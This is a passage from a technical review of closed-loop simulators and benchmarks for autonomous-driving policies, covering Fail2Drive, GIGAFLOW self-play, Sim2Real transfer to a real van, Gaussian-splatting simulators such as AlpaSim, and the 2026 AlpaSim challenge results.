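Gerstenecker and colleagues studied four of the policies more closely. All four drove almost perfectly on one set of roads but failed completely when a wall, usually printed with a picture of a road, stood across the lane. One of them, TransFuser++, has lidar, which detects a wall whatever is printed on it. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object, yet its score at a construction site fell from 100 to 0 when the cones were removed and only the large warning sign remained. It had apparently learned to change lanes for cones rather than to avoid any object in its lane. The policies' combined score (a harmonic mean of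 driving score and success rate) fell 7% when a change affected only what to brake for, and 54% when the situation called for a manoeuvre that is rare in the training data, such as stopping behind an obstacle and waiting.

Some policies score much lower on Fail2Drive's unaltered routes than on Bench2Drive. TCP dropped from a published Bench2Drive score of 59.9 to 24.7, and Orion from 77.8 to 53.0, while SimLingo dropped only from 85.1 to 82.6. All of Fail2Drive's routes are in Town13, one large CARLA map, so the change of streets may lower some policies' scores more than the deliberate alterations do.

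Gerstenecker and colleagues say they do not claim direct transfer to real driving. They argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road. That seems right for a policy trained in CARLA, since one that can't cope with a missing cone there is unlikely to cope with real roadworks. It doesn't follow for a policy trained on photographs, which might fail in CARLA because of the graphics but still recognise a real wall.

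### Predicting the CARLA score without driving

A closed-loop evaluation can take up to 384 GPU-hours, so a test on recorded data that predicted the closed-loop score would save a lot of computing. In 2018 Codevilla, López and colleagues looked for such a test in CARLA's two simplest towns. They compared errors in predicted steering with a single closed-loop measure, the success rate, and proposed two error measures that tracked it fairly well.

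Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the study with more towns, the Longest6 routes and nine closed-loop measures, including collisions and red-light violations. They made 82 versions of TransFuser by varying the network's size, sensors and training length, and by randomly disabling 10% to 30% of some networks. The two measures from 2018 now correlated with the driving score at only 0.22 and 0.56. The best existing measure, the distance between the end of the planned path and the end of the expert's, correlated at about 0.61. NAVSIM's PDM score also did worse in CARLA than it had in nuPlan.

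Their own proposal gives more weight to errors that occur where the network is unsure:

$$\text{weighted error} = \text{average of } u_i^{\gamma} \times \text{error}_i$$

Aich and colleagues estimate the uncertainty $u_i$ for a recorded moment by running the network several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its outputs vary. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how strongly uncertainty counts. A 10-centimetre error then counts for almost nothing on an empty straight road, where the outputs barely vary, but for a lot beside a pedestrian, where they vary widely. The sum of these weighted errors had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, a 13% improvement by their account. It explains 48% of the variation in driving scores, up from 37%.

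With 82 networks, a correlation of 0.69 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.79, and the real uncertainty is larger because many of the networks are near-copies. The improvement is therefore less certain than the general finding that errors on recordings predict closed-loop driving poorly. Wang and colleagues found a much stronger link between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, but they compared different designs, while Aich and colleagues compared variants of a single design, which is closer to the choice a developer faces when deciding which new networks to test.

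These comparisons still use CARLA's driving score. To test whether the pattern holds outside CARLA, Aich and colleagues trained small camera-only networks for two miniature vehicles. One drove indoors on a level floor, past traffic lights and moving toys, and the uncertainty-weighted error had the highest correlation with all five driving measures. The other, a converted radio-controlled car, drove a longer outdoor route with five turns and three pedestrians. On that route, the weighted error best predicted success, but the unweighted error better predicted the driving score. Tests on full-sized cars remain to be done.

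### From CARLA to a Ford van

Few researchers have put a CARLA-trained policy in a real car. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) did so with an electric Ford van in Madison, Wisconsin. Their policy, DriveVLM-RL, learned by trial and error in CARLA, where a model that relates images to text helped to grade its driving during training only.

Huang and colleagues first had to replace the policy's input and output. In CARLA, the simulator gave the policy a complete top-down map of its surroundings, which no real sensor provides. They instead used an off-the-shelf network to label each pixel of the front camera's image as road, vehicle, person and so on, then projected the labels onto a top-down map, assuming flat ground. On 200 CARLA frames, the projected road overlapped the true road by 35%, and vehicles and pedestrians overlapped their true positions by less than 1%.

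The policy's output, steering and throttle commands, suited CARLA's default car. The new version outputs a path curvature $\kappa$ and a speed, and a formula converts the curvature into a wheel angle for a vehicle with wheelbase *L*:

$$\delta = \arctan(L\kappa)$$

For a turn with a 10-metre radius, the CARLA car (*L* = 2.875 m) needs a steering angle of 16 degrees and the van (*L* = 3.67 m) needs 20. After the policy was retrained in CARLA with the new output, its success rate there fell from 57% to 37%. Retraining with the camera-based map as well brought it down to 27%. The original policy, given the camera-based map without further training, succeeded 20% of the time.

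Huang and colleagues ran 20 trials of each of three tasks on the road, with no training on real data. They compared DriveVLM-RL with VLM-RL, a policy that had a simpler grader and went through the same conversion.

| Successful runs | DriveVLM-RL | VLM-RL |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, after conversion | 8 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Van: following a car | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Van: passing a stationary obstacle | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
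| Van: stop sign with a pedestrian | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The van did better than the simulated car because its tasks were much easier. It drove at no more than 15 km/h on straight or gently curving roads, one task at a time, on a single day, while the CARLA routes had dense traffic and traffic lights. In four CARLA towns where it had not trained, the policy succeeded on at most 10% of routes. The trials are good evidence that the converted input and output work on a real vehicle, but Huang and colleagues don't present them as evidence of general driving ability.

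It is also unclear how much of the stopping came from the policy. When Huang and colleagues replayed recorded footage of the stop-sign task through it, the pedestrian's presence lowered the requested speed only from 32.4 to 30.0 km/h, which would not slow a van already capped at 15 km/h. Replay only roughly predicts closed-loop behaviour, but the published pseudocode for the van's safety layer also includes an emergency brake for nearby obstacles. That layer can't explain the difference between the policies, since VLM-RL had it too and still needed the safety driver in 16 of the 20 stop-sign trials.

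CARLA ranked the two policies correctly, but the gap of two runs in 30 between them did not indicate how far apart they would be on the van. It is impossible to tell whether the simulator was at fault, because the simulated and real tasks were different. Separating the simulator's effect from that of the task would take a paired test, in which the same software drives the same scene in simulation and in reality. Waabi and a group in Munich have run such tests.

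## GIGAFLOW: giving up camera images for speed

A Bench2Drive evaluation in CARLA took its designers at least 24 GPU-hours and covered about 1.8 hours of driving. In 24 GPU-hours, Apple's GIGAFLOW simulator simulates about 126 years of driving. It does not simulate cameras or lidar. It represents road users as rectangles on a flat map and gives their positions directly to the driving policy, as nuPlan does.

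Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, attribute the difficulty of driving to uncertainty and to other people. Drivers don't know where others are heading or how careful they are, and they usually can't see part of the road. A policy can encounter these problems without camera images, and the less computation each encounter takes, the more encounters it can learn from. The team concedes that its simulated world is simple but argues that "simulation at massive scale makes up for much of this simplicity".

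One diagnostic test supports the point about scale. An obstruction closes all but one lane of a highway, and cars driven by copies of the policy have to merge. After 5 billion training steps, cars in the leftmost lane usually failed to get through, but after 100 billion, every car got through.

### How one program runs 38,400 worlds

GIGAFLOW keeps the state of 38,400 separate worlds, each with up to 150 vehicles, in large arrays spread over eight GPUs. It updates all of them with the same operations, in four stages:

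1. It collects what each vehicle can observe: its own speed and place in the lane, nearby road edges and stop lines, and the 20 nearest road users. GIGAFLOW computes the map part in advance for every metre of lane and only looks it up here.
2. A single network chooses an action for every vehicle in one large batch. There are 12 actions, each a combination of a change in forward acceleration and a change in sideways acceleration.
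3. A simple vehicle model moves everyone forward by 0.3 seconds.
4. The program checks for collisions and for vehicles off the road.

In the last stage, GIGAFLOW divides each map into a grid and compares only vehicles that share a cell. Comparing every pair of vehicles would be slow, because 38,400 full worlds contain about 430 million pairs. GIGAFLOW detects crashes but doesn't simulate what happens in them.

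The network learns by trial and error from the experience of all the vehicles at once. Training skips about 80% of the steps, mostly uneventful driving from which the network would learn almost nothing, and this more than doubles training speed.

GIGAFLOW simulates and learns from about 1.2 million steps a second, where a step is one vehicle moving for 0.3 seconds. A full training run covers a trillion steps, or 1.6 billion km, and takes 1,900 GPU-hours. At the reported cost of under $5 per million km, the run costs about $8,000. If one vehicle in 50 is under test, each second of its simulated driving takes about 0.001 GPU-seconds, some 2,000 times less than in the illustrative camera-based test in the opening section.

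Simulating the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would take about two and a half days on the eight GPUs and cost around $2,200. The number of miles is therefore no longer the obstacle, and the value of the result depends on how closely a simulated mile resembles a real one.

### One network, many drivers

In *self-play*, a policy learns by driving among copies of itself. Identical copies would all behave alike, so GIGAFLOW gives each one its own vehicle body, priorities and random destination on the map, with up to three waypoints along the way. The vehicles range from 0.8 to 7 metres long.

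The priorities are weights in the reward that each vehicle tries to maximise. Reaching a waypoint earns 1 point, and a collision at speed *v* (in m/s) costs

$$\alpha + 0.1\,v$$

with $\alpha$ drawn at random between 0 and 3. At 10 m/s, a crash costs the most reckless driver 1 point, which a single waypoint makes up for, and the most careful one 4 points. Other random weights cover red lights, comfort, reversing and keeping to the lane. The network receives its own vehicle's weights but nobody else's, so it has to be ready for a car that may not stop. In addition, up to 5% of vehicles sometimes fail to see others, and up to 10% brake hard for no reason. IDM traffic has no such drivers.

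After training, a tester can set the weights to produce reactive traffic with a chosen driving style. Distelzweig and colleagues made their cautious and aggressive traffic this way, with a smaller network. Cutting the collision weight to a tenth of its value raised at-fault collisions from 3.7% to 4.9%, and halving the speed limit slowed the cars by 2.2 m/s on average. Creating these styles requires no recordings, but without recordings the tester doesn't know how common each style is on real streets.

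On the 2023 version of Waymo's realism score, GIGAFLOW's traffic reached 0.62, against 0.66 for the best model trained on recordings. That is a good result for a policy trained without human data, although Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gained 0.02 by adding noise to the positions to imitate labelling errors. Pedestrians are the least realistic part of the traffic. *TerraZero* (2026), a later self-play simulator, criticises GIGAFLOW for giving all road users the same dynamics, so that pedestrians move like very small cars with a tight turning circle.

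### Waymax, GPUDrive and PufferDrive

GIGAFLOW is closed-source, so most other researchers use open simulators that also leave out the sensors. The speed of two of these, GPUDrive and PufferDrive, is measured in steps per second, where a step is 0.1 seconds of one vehicle's driving. The figures below include the time spent running and training the network. In *PufferDrive 2.0*, Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured the two open simulators on a consumer graphics card, whereas GIGAFLOW ran on data-centre GPUs with a network about ten times larger.

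| Simulator | Steps per second on one GPU | GPU-microseconds per simulated second of one vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| GIGAFLOW | 150,000 | 22 |
| GPUDrive | 50,000 | 200 |
| PufferDrive 2.0 | 320,000 | 31 |

Simulation speeds measured without running the policy network are much higher and can mislead. *GPUDrive* (2024) reports over a million steps per second. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) reports a similar speed for PufferDrive, but only 46,000 steps per second with training included, on a less powerful GPU. The speed of an evaluation falls somewhere between the two, because the policy has to choose actions but doesn't have to learn.

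PufferDrive 2.0 leaves out traffic lights and overpasses, which were planned for the next version. Waymax, from Waymo, is slower than GPUDrive but hides objects that are blocked from view. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, GPUDrive and PufferDrive give each vehicle a full view of its surroundings, though GPUDrive's developers also offer it for research on limited perception.

### Results in other simulators

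Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one GIGAFLOW policy in three simulators it had not trained in. On nuPlan's Val14 scenes with IDM traffic, it scored 93.8, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier planner. On CARLA's Longest6 routes, it scored 92, compared with 83 for the best rule-based driver. The CARLA result is slightly less impressive than it looks because GIGAFLOW trains on distorted copies of CARLA's maps.

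In Waymax, the policy drove among IDM cars in 44,097 eight-second scenes from Waymo's recordings and collided in 187 of them, or 0.43%. The recorded humans "collide" in 0.61% of scenes, which suggests that rates this low are within the test's labelling error. The team reviewed all 187 collisions and judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, an IDM car swerved into the policy's car or the scene began with two road users overlapping.

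These scores support the fairly narrow conclusion that a planner given good position data can learn to handle several kinds of simulated traffic without observing a human driver. They are weaker evidence of how it would handle human drivers, because most of the cars it met in these tests follow hand-written rules.

### Three million kilometres among copies

In a test inside its own simulator, the GIGAFLOW policy drove an average of over 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, before a collision or a departure from the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with the US average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km and an estimate of one crash per 24,800 km for human drivers in San Francisco.

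For this test, the team made the world easier than in training. Copies of the policy drove all 50 cars, with weights that put safety first. The team removed the noise from the cars' movements, restored regular traffic lights and let the policy decide 15 times a second instead of about three. It also made vehicles seem 10 cm larger on each side. The average speed was about 20 km/h.

The figure therefore measures how rarely careful copies of one policy collide with each other. Each car nearly always anticipates the others correctly, because they would all do the same in its place. This is useful for keeping traffic stable in long simulations, but the figure isn't a crash rate for driving among people. In Waymax, the policy had five avoidable collisions in 98 hours of driving, or about one every 20 hours, compared with one every 17.5 years among copies of itself. The traffic model accounts for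 only part of that difference, because Waymax's scenes contain more conflicts than ordinary driving and some of its cars behave erratically.

Tiny flaws in the simulator also affect rates this low. Most of the remaining road departures came from gaps, some less than a millimetre wide, between neighbouring lanes in the map files. The team spent much of its effort finding such errors.

An attempt to reproduce GIGAFLOW illustrates how copies of a policy that train together can learn the wrong rules and drive in ways human drivers would not expect. For *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies in PufferDrive on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them in a real car. They staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in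 59% of cases. Hiding the stop line from the policy changed the outcome in only one encounter. At some red lights, the policy used the oncoming lane to drive round the stop line, because the penalty applied only to crossing it.

Their policies scored at most 23 on Longest6, against GIGAFLOW's 92, and had networks a tenth of the size, so GIGAFLOW may well have fewer such habits. But more training alone doesn't seem to remove the underlying problem. Distelzweig and colleagues trained self-play planners for 100 billion steps, a tenth of GIGAFLOW's total. The planners collided far more with IDM cars than with copies of themselves, and their collisions with IDM cars did not fall steadily during training. They lacked GIGAFLOW's varied priorities, which Distelzweig and colleagues consider an effective but resource-intensive remedy.

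### Testing against recorded people

Adding a little human driving data is a remedy that takes fewer resources. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* first trains a small network to imitate recorded drivers. The policy then trains by self-play in PufferDrive and is penalized when its choices stray far from that network's. The table shows collision rates on 10,000 Waymo scenes not used in training.

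| Training | Among copies | With replayed humans | With replayed humans, at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Self-play and 30 minutes of human driving | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Self-play and 3 hours of human driving | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| SMART, 52 days of human driving | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |

Adding half an hour of recorded human driving to training cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. The remaining crashes were also milder. In 23% of the self-play policy's at-fault collisions, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 2% for a policy trained with human data. The self-play policy drove fast and squeezed through narrow gaps, which works when the other vehicles are copies of itself that make room.

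Some of the collisions with replayed humans are false alarms, but these affect every row and probably don't explain the differences between rows. The study doesn't show whether the improvement would carry over to the road. The at-fault rate of the policies with human data rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% on the 200 hardest scenes.

### Can added noise replace a camera?

GIGAFLOW can't reproduce a detector missing a cyclist against low sun or a lidar return arriving late, and it can't test end-to-end policies. A common reply is that a policy only needs to cope with imperfect information, which a simulator can supply with little computation by adding noise. GIGAFLOW adds noise to each vehicle's data about itself and to its movements, and drops 40% to 50% of the map points at random. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that the policy then coped with wrong traffic-light states and obstacles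 that appeared suddenly in nuPlan's and Waymax's labels.

Evidence suggests that varying how cars respond during training helps a policy handle cars that respond differently. Sisask and colleagues varied each car's steering and acceleration by up to 10% without including the changes in the policy's inputs. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond differently from those in PufferDrive.

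The evidence is much weaker for perception, because nuPlan's labels are cleaner than a car's live detections. Random noise also doesn't reproduce the long misses that glare can cause. If a detector independently misses a pedestrian in 10% of steps, at ten steps a second, the chance of missing the same person for two full seconds is 1 in 10²⁰. Low sun could cause a miss that long in one encounter out of a thousand, and a policy trained on independent errors would have had no practice with it. A simulator could also make objects vanish for seconds at a time, but its developers would need real drives to find out when, and for how long, detectors fail.

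GIGAFLOW does not vary sensor delay. Its policy makes only about three decisions a second in training, but each uses current positions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that perception needs much closer modelling and that claims about the physical world first require work on transferring the policies to it.

Developers who put self-play policies into real vehicles have used more than artificial noise. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a policy trained by self-play on scenes from the developers' own driving logs. The developers added real errors made by the cars' perception systems and varied other conditions at random. The policy then drove a car on a crowded city road in a video demonstration, which is evidence that the transfer can work but not of how often the car would fail. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, also trains with self-play, but a separate safety layer checks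 each planned path for collisions before the truck follows it.

Other researchers have restored simple images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) adds a camera view to PufferDrive and still reaches 50,000 steps per second on one GPU. After its perception was lightly adapted, the policy also drove from real-world observations. *Pictura* (2026) likewise draws each vehicle's view from the simulator's map and boxes. Such images let a policy practise driving from a camera's viewpoint, but they contain little of the glare, dirt and clutter that make real images hard to interpret.

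## AlpaSim: rebuilding recorded drives as worlds to drive in

GIGAFLOW produces no camera images, and CARLA's look like a video game. Neural reconstruction produces fairly realistic images of real streets and still lets a policy choose its own path through those streets. NVIDIA's open-source simulator AlpaSim, in which Gao and colleagues compared openpilot with its rivals, uses this method.

### A street made of coloured blobs

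A 20-second drive yields hundreds of photographs from known positions. In Gaussian splatting, the method behind NAVSIM's rendered views, AlpaSim and most recent simulators of this type, a program fills the scene with soft, semi-transparent blobs. Each has a position, a stretched shape, a colour and an opacity. To draw one pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera and adds up the colours of the blobs it crosses. Counting from the camera, blob *i* gets the weight

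$$w_i = \alpha_i \prod_{j<i} (1-\alpha_j)$$

where $\alpha_i$ is its opacity along that ray. If a ray crosses blobs with opacities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, their weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.18, so the nearest blob dominates and the others show through. The program compares the drawn image with the photograph, adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference, and repeats this thousands of times.

A car that drove through the recording would leave a smear if its blobs stayed still, so the program gives each vehicle its own set of blobs that moves with it. The simulator can later move that set somewhere else or delete it. When the ego vehicle leaves the recorded path, the simulator starts the rays from the camera's new position and adds up the blobs in the same way.

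The new view is often worse, because the photographs only show how the scene looks from the recorded path. Photographs taken while driving straight towards a parked van give only a rough idea of its distance, so the program might place the van's rear at 22 metres instead of 20 and make it slightly larger to compensate. The image still looks right from the recorded path, but from 3 metres to the side, the van appears about 16 pixels out of place in an image 1,600 pixels wide that covers 70 degrees. From half a metre to the side, the error is under 3 pixels. Different errors of this kind in thousands of blobs produce blur and floating specks that get worse with distance from the path. Surfaces that no camera recorded, such as the far side of the van, are missing.

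Li and colleagues trained a network to repair such images, using pairs of deliberately unfinished reconstructions and the matching photographs. The network makes a large difference to some policies. In AETHER, their simulator, VAD completed 42% of its route with the network and 10% without it.

### From UniSim to HUGSIM

UniSim, which researchers at the self-driving truck company Waabi published in 2023, showed that a reconstructed scene could supply both camera and lidar data in a closed loop. It stored the scene in a neural field, a network that returns the appearance of any point in space. NeuroNCAP (2024) used reconstructed scenes to stage collisions modelled on European crash-avoidance tests, with a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a second study by the team behind Lao Siji, reports that UniAD crashed in 89% of the runs and VAD in 93%.

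HUGSIM switched to Gaussian splatting, which made rendering fast enough for real time. It also inserts extra vehicles in 81% of its scenarios, and in a quarter of all scenarios it steers one of them at the ego vehicle. The recorded human drive, which can't react to the inserted vehicles, scores 0.88 without them and 0.15 with them.

Li and colleagues' comparison of renderers, described earlier, also covered views from 3 metres off the recorded path. A lower FID means more realistic images. The detection columns give the score of UniAD's object detector, which was 0.380 on real images. The last column gives the average distance between the paths UniAD planned from rendered and from real images on the recorded path.

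| Simulator | FID, on path | FID, 3 m off | Detection, on path | Detection, 3 m off | Change in plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniSim (rebuilt by Li and colleagues) | 136.4 | 162.1 | 0.107 | 0.091 | 1.45 m |
| NeuroNCAP | 40.4 | 60.0 | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.80 m |
| HUGSIM | 37.4 | 60.7 | 0.241 | 0.197 | 0.52 m |
| AETHER | 16.9 | 25.5 | 0.265 | 0.242 | 0.41 m |

The detector's score fell much more from the switch to rendered images than from the 3-metre shift. On HUGSIM's images it fell by 0.139 on the recorded path and by another 0.044 off it. The comparison comes from AETHER's developers, and their version of UniSim may be worse than the original, so the first row is weak evidence about UniSim.

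Image quality also doesn't fully explain why policies drive badly away from the recorded path. In AETHER, UniAD's driving score fell from 0.52 when it started on that path to 0.25 when it started 3 metres to the side, although its detector kept at least 94% of its on-path score over that range. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern with NAVSIM's displaced views. Across AETHER's four policies, 64% of at-fault collisions happened at steps where the simulator's fidelity flag marked the images as trustworthy. Either the policy or the renderer could be at fault in the other 36%.

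### How AlpaSim runs a scene

AlpaSim splits the simulation loop into separate programs, which NVIDIA calls services, for rendering, traffic, physics, vehicle control and the driving policy. A central program, the runtime, passes data between them, and each service can run on its own GPU. Researchers can replace one service without changing the others, as *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) did when it swapped the renderer for a model that generates video.

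The split also keeps GPUs busy when more than one scene runs at once. At the opening section's illustrative rates, rendering six images takes 120 milliseconds and running the policy takes 100, each on its own GPU. With one scene, a step takes 220 milliseconds, and each GPU is idle about half the time. With two scenes, the policy runs on one while the renderer draws the other, so a step finishes every 120 milliseconds. GPU time per step, including idle time, falls from 440 milliseconds to 240.

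NVIDIA released AlpaSim with about 900 reconstructed scenes of 20 seconds each, or about five hours of driving. Each scene takes about 1.5 GB of disk space. The example run needs one GPU, and for training a policy inside the simulator, NVIDIA recommends a GPU with at least 40 GB of memory.

The best available estimate of the compute needed to run AlpaSim comes from a contest entry. Shu, Hong and Guo (2026), in *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer*, used about 80 GPU-hours for 11,114 rollouts in which the policy drove for 5 seconds. That is 26 GPU-seconds per rollout, or about 5 per simulated second, for a policy that uses one camera and plans twice a second. The figure is somewhat too high because each rollout also includes a replayed lead-in before the policy takes over, but it is still well below the 13 to 210 GPU-seconds of Bench2Drive in CARLA. For a second contest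 entry, Lao Siji, Gao and colleagues used 36 GPU-hours to collect all the rollouts and train on them. If the rollouts ran their full length, they covered roughly 60,000 simulated seconds, so simulation took at most about 2 GPU-seconds per simulated second. Neither figure includes reconstructing the scenes.

Traffic in AlpaSim's released scenes repeats its recorded movements. NVIDIA planned to add reactive traffic models such as CAT-K, but its 2026 contest used replay. Gao and colleagues saw the false alarms typical of replay. When their car stopped at the right moment but set off later than the human driver had, the replayed car behind ran into it.

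### What moved the 2026 leaderboard

The AlpaSim challenge, which NVIDIA ran with the University of Hong Kong and the research lab KE:SAI, opened in June 2026. One track, PAI-AV, used scenes from nine countries, and the other used private scenes in the nuPlan format, where a policy drove for 5 seconds. Both used AlpaSim's usual score, which is zero for a drive with a serious fault, such as leaving the road, and otherwise depends on progress relative to the human driver.

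The ranking did not use the average of these scores. It used a *capability score* from item response theory, a method that examiners use to grade tests whose questions differ in difficulty. A common version of the theory gives the chance that policy *p* passes scene *s* as

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_s(\theta_p - b_s)}}$$

where $\theta_p$ is the policy's ability, $b_s$ the scene's difficulty, and $a_s$ how sharply the scene separates strong policies from weak ones. The program estimates all of these values together from everyone's results. A policy's rank can therefore depend on which scenes it fails, as well as on how many.

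Shu and colleagues won the nuPlan track. The table shows how their entries scored on its 1,000 hidden scenes. All of them build on a network that KE:SAI had published, and the first row shows that network's own result.

| Entry | Capability score | Mean scene score | Distance per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| KE:SAI's network, unchanged | 2444 | 0.9205 | 0.83 km |
| GuardLTF (lite), the winner | 2573 | 0.9693 | 1.77 km |
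| GuardLTF (safeguards) | 2548 | 0.9711 | 1.96 km |
| GuardLTF (+lead) | 2552 | 0.9751 | 3.55 km |
| GuardLTF (full) | 2535 | 0.9763 | 2.28 km |

Each of the three measures puts a different GuardLTF variant first. The winning variant has the lowest mean score and the shortest distance per incident of the four. Chance could explain much of this, because the 95% intervals of the capability scores are about 300 points wide. On Shu and colleagues' own test scenes the car covered about 23 metres per scene, or roughly 23 km over 1,000 scenes, so the gap between 3.55 and 2.28 km per incident amounts to three or four scenes with an incident. The improvement over the unchanged network is more certain, because on 3,625 separate scenes the full version cut the number with a collision or road departure from 103 to 45.

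The winning entry consists of KE:SAI's network and three hand-written rules. The first rule keeps the car stopped if it is standing still when the policy takes over. The second releases it once the network plans to accelerate and the vehicle ahead has moved off. The third replaces any plan that leaves the predicted road with the closest plan that stays on it. Shu and colleagues tuned the thresholds for this simulator and don't expect the rules to adapt to other situations.

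Margins of a few scenes make small faults in the scoring software matter. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), the contest's official page, lists several. In the first version, some scenes could record a violation even for a car that followed the human's path exactly. After the contest reopened in September, the nuPlan track ran without its off-road check, and the algorithm for that check had a separate fault. In Shu and colleagues' tests, 92 of the 103 scenes in which KE:SAI's unchanged network failed were road departures, so without the check about nine in ten of those failures would have gone unnoticed. The organisers planned to rerun the scoring of existing entries.

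The scorer also failed some cars for leaving the 4-metre corridor around the route when they hadn't. On October 22 the organisers released a fix, re-scored all existing official results and updated both leaderboards, keeping the old standings available for comparison. The mean scores of the four GuardLTF variants differ by at most 0.007, equivalent to changing the scores of seven scenes from one to zero, so a fault that affected even a few entries unequally could reorder closely matched teams.

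The final PAI-AV suite is also larger and may take nearly ten times as long to run. If the extra time comes entirely from extra scenes, the random error in a mean score shrinks to about a third. The organisers also planned extra final runs for the leading teams, one in PAI-AV and two in nuPlan, to reduce the effect of variation between runs.

They planned to leave Harmonizer, a model that repairs rendered images, off in the initial runs and turn it on only for the PAI-AV finals. Li and colleagues' experiments with their own repair network suggest how much this could affect results. Removing that network changed whether a collision occurred in 10% of UniAD's rollouts and 15% of TransFuser's, compared with 5% to 6% between identical repeated runs. It also lowered UniAD's score from 0.44 to 0.37. Harmonizer may behave differently, but the ranking of teams that qualified on unrepaired images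 could well change in the finals.

The organisers moved the nuPlan deadline from October 31 to November 16 after teams complained about the timing of their new KE:SAI baseline, so that everyone could build on it.

The third-placed entry on the PAI-AV track's private leaderboard, Lao Siji, owed part of its score to handling AlpaSim's controller well. The controller tries to match the planned positions and has no penalty for steering, so when a plan demands more braking than the brakes can deliver, it steers to make up the difference and spins the car. This happened in 32 of 433 test scenes when Gao and colleagues sent the network's plans straight to the controller. They added a speed-control program that prevented the spins and also kept a distance from the vehicle ahead, which raised the score from 0.785 to 0.908. Without the program, Lao Siji scored about the same as KE:SAI's policy, which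 got 0.774. Avoiding those spins is mostly a skill for this simulator, though keeping a distance is also useful in real driving.

The scorer also ignores traffic lights, so running a red one carries no direct penalty. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AXE*, a report on another PAI-AV entry, that their planner can run red lights. For both reasons, a high rank on this leaderboard is weak evidence that a policy obeys traffic rules.

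### KE:SAI's small policy on several benchmarks

On November 2, 2026, KE:SAI published the network that the nuPlan winners built on. It has 68 million parameters, and KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that it scores higher in AlpaSim than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, NVIDIA's 10-billion-parameter driving models. KE:SAI trained its network in under a day on eight GPUs with about 1,800 hours of public recordings, while NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours of private recordings.

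The policy receives the current front-camera image, the image from a second earlier and the car's speed. It can also receive points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the route. KE:SAI added these inputs in stages because networks tend to take shortcuts. A policy that always receives the car's speed learns to maintain it, because that is usually right in recordings, and then brakes late. One that always receives the route steers towards the next point even when the point lies off the road. The network therefore learned first to recognise roads and objects, then to drive using its speed, and finally to use route points, which were left out of three quarters of the training examples in the last stage.

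KE:SAI ran the same weights on six benchmarks and reports that they perform about as well as the best imitation-trained policy on each. Gao and colleagues tested the policy against its rivals in three simulators that use reconstructed scenes, including Odyssey, which has long routes. The first three columns give each simulator's main score, on different scales. The last three give the share of junction turns each policy passed in the *LaWanle* study, which tested 269 turns.

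| Driver | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey | Turns, AlpaSim | Turns, HUGSIM | Turns, Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lao Siji | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 | 76% | 47% | 56% |
| KE:SAI's policy | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 | 54% | 51% | 41% |
| openpilot | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 | 19% | 3% | 11% |
| DrivoR | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 | 13% | 54% | 38% |
| WA-JEPA | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 | 9% | 68% | 33% |
| AutoVLA | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 | 19% | 42% | 13% |
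| UniAD | 0.119 | 0.327 | 4.6 | 4% | 57% | 9% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | – | – | – | 66% | 42% | 28% |
| Human's recording | – | – | – | 100% | 88% | 89% |

The rankings agree only partly. Across the seven policies with overall scores, the rank correlation is 0.71 between AlpaSim and Odyssey, 0.64 between Odyssey and HUGSIM, and 0.21 between AlpaSim and HUGSIM. Seven policies are too few for precise correlations, but some of the differences in rank are large. WA-JEPA comes first on HUGSIM, nearly tied with Lao Siji and KE:SAI's policy, but fifth on AlpaSim. Openpilot comes third on AlpaSim but last on HUGSIM, where it often stalls.

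Lao Siji and KE:SAI's policy beat openpilot, DrivoR, AutoVLA and UniAD in all three simulators, which is the firmest result in the table. But both had been trained on AlpaSim's training scenes, and KE:SAI's policy also received route points taken from the recorded drive.

KE:SAI's lead over Alpamayo is less clear on turns. Alpamayo 1.5 passed more turns than KE:SAI's policy in AlpaSim but fewer in the other two simulators. The AlpaSim comparison covers only 57 turns, and the 95% intervals overlap, at 52% to 78% for Alpamayo and 40% to 69% for KE:SAI. Five policies had a "home" benchmark, one that their developers trained them on or reported results for. Gao and colleagues found that these policies passed 64% of turns on their home benchmark and 36% on the other two.

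The recorded human drive also fails some turns. On Odyssey it is scored as leaving the road in 11% of them, probably because of errors in the maps or the scoring, since the driver completed these turns in reality. On HUGSIM it collides in 12%, very likely because the recording can't react to the inserted vehicles.

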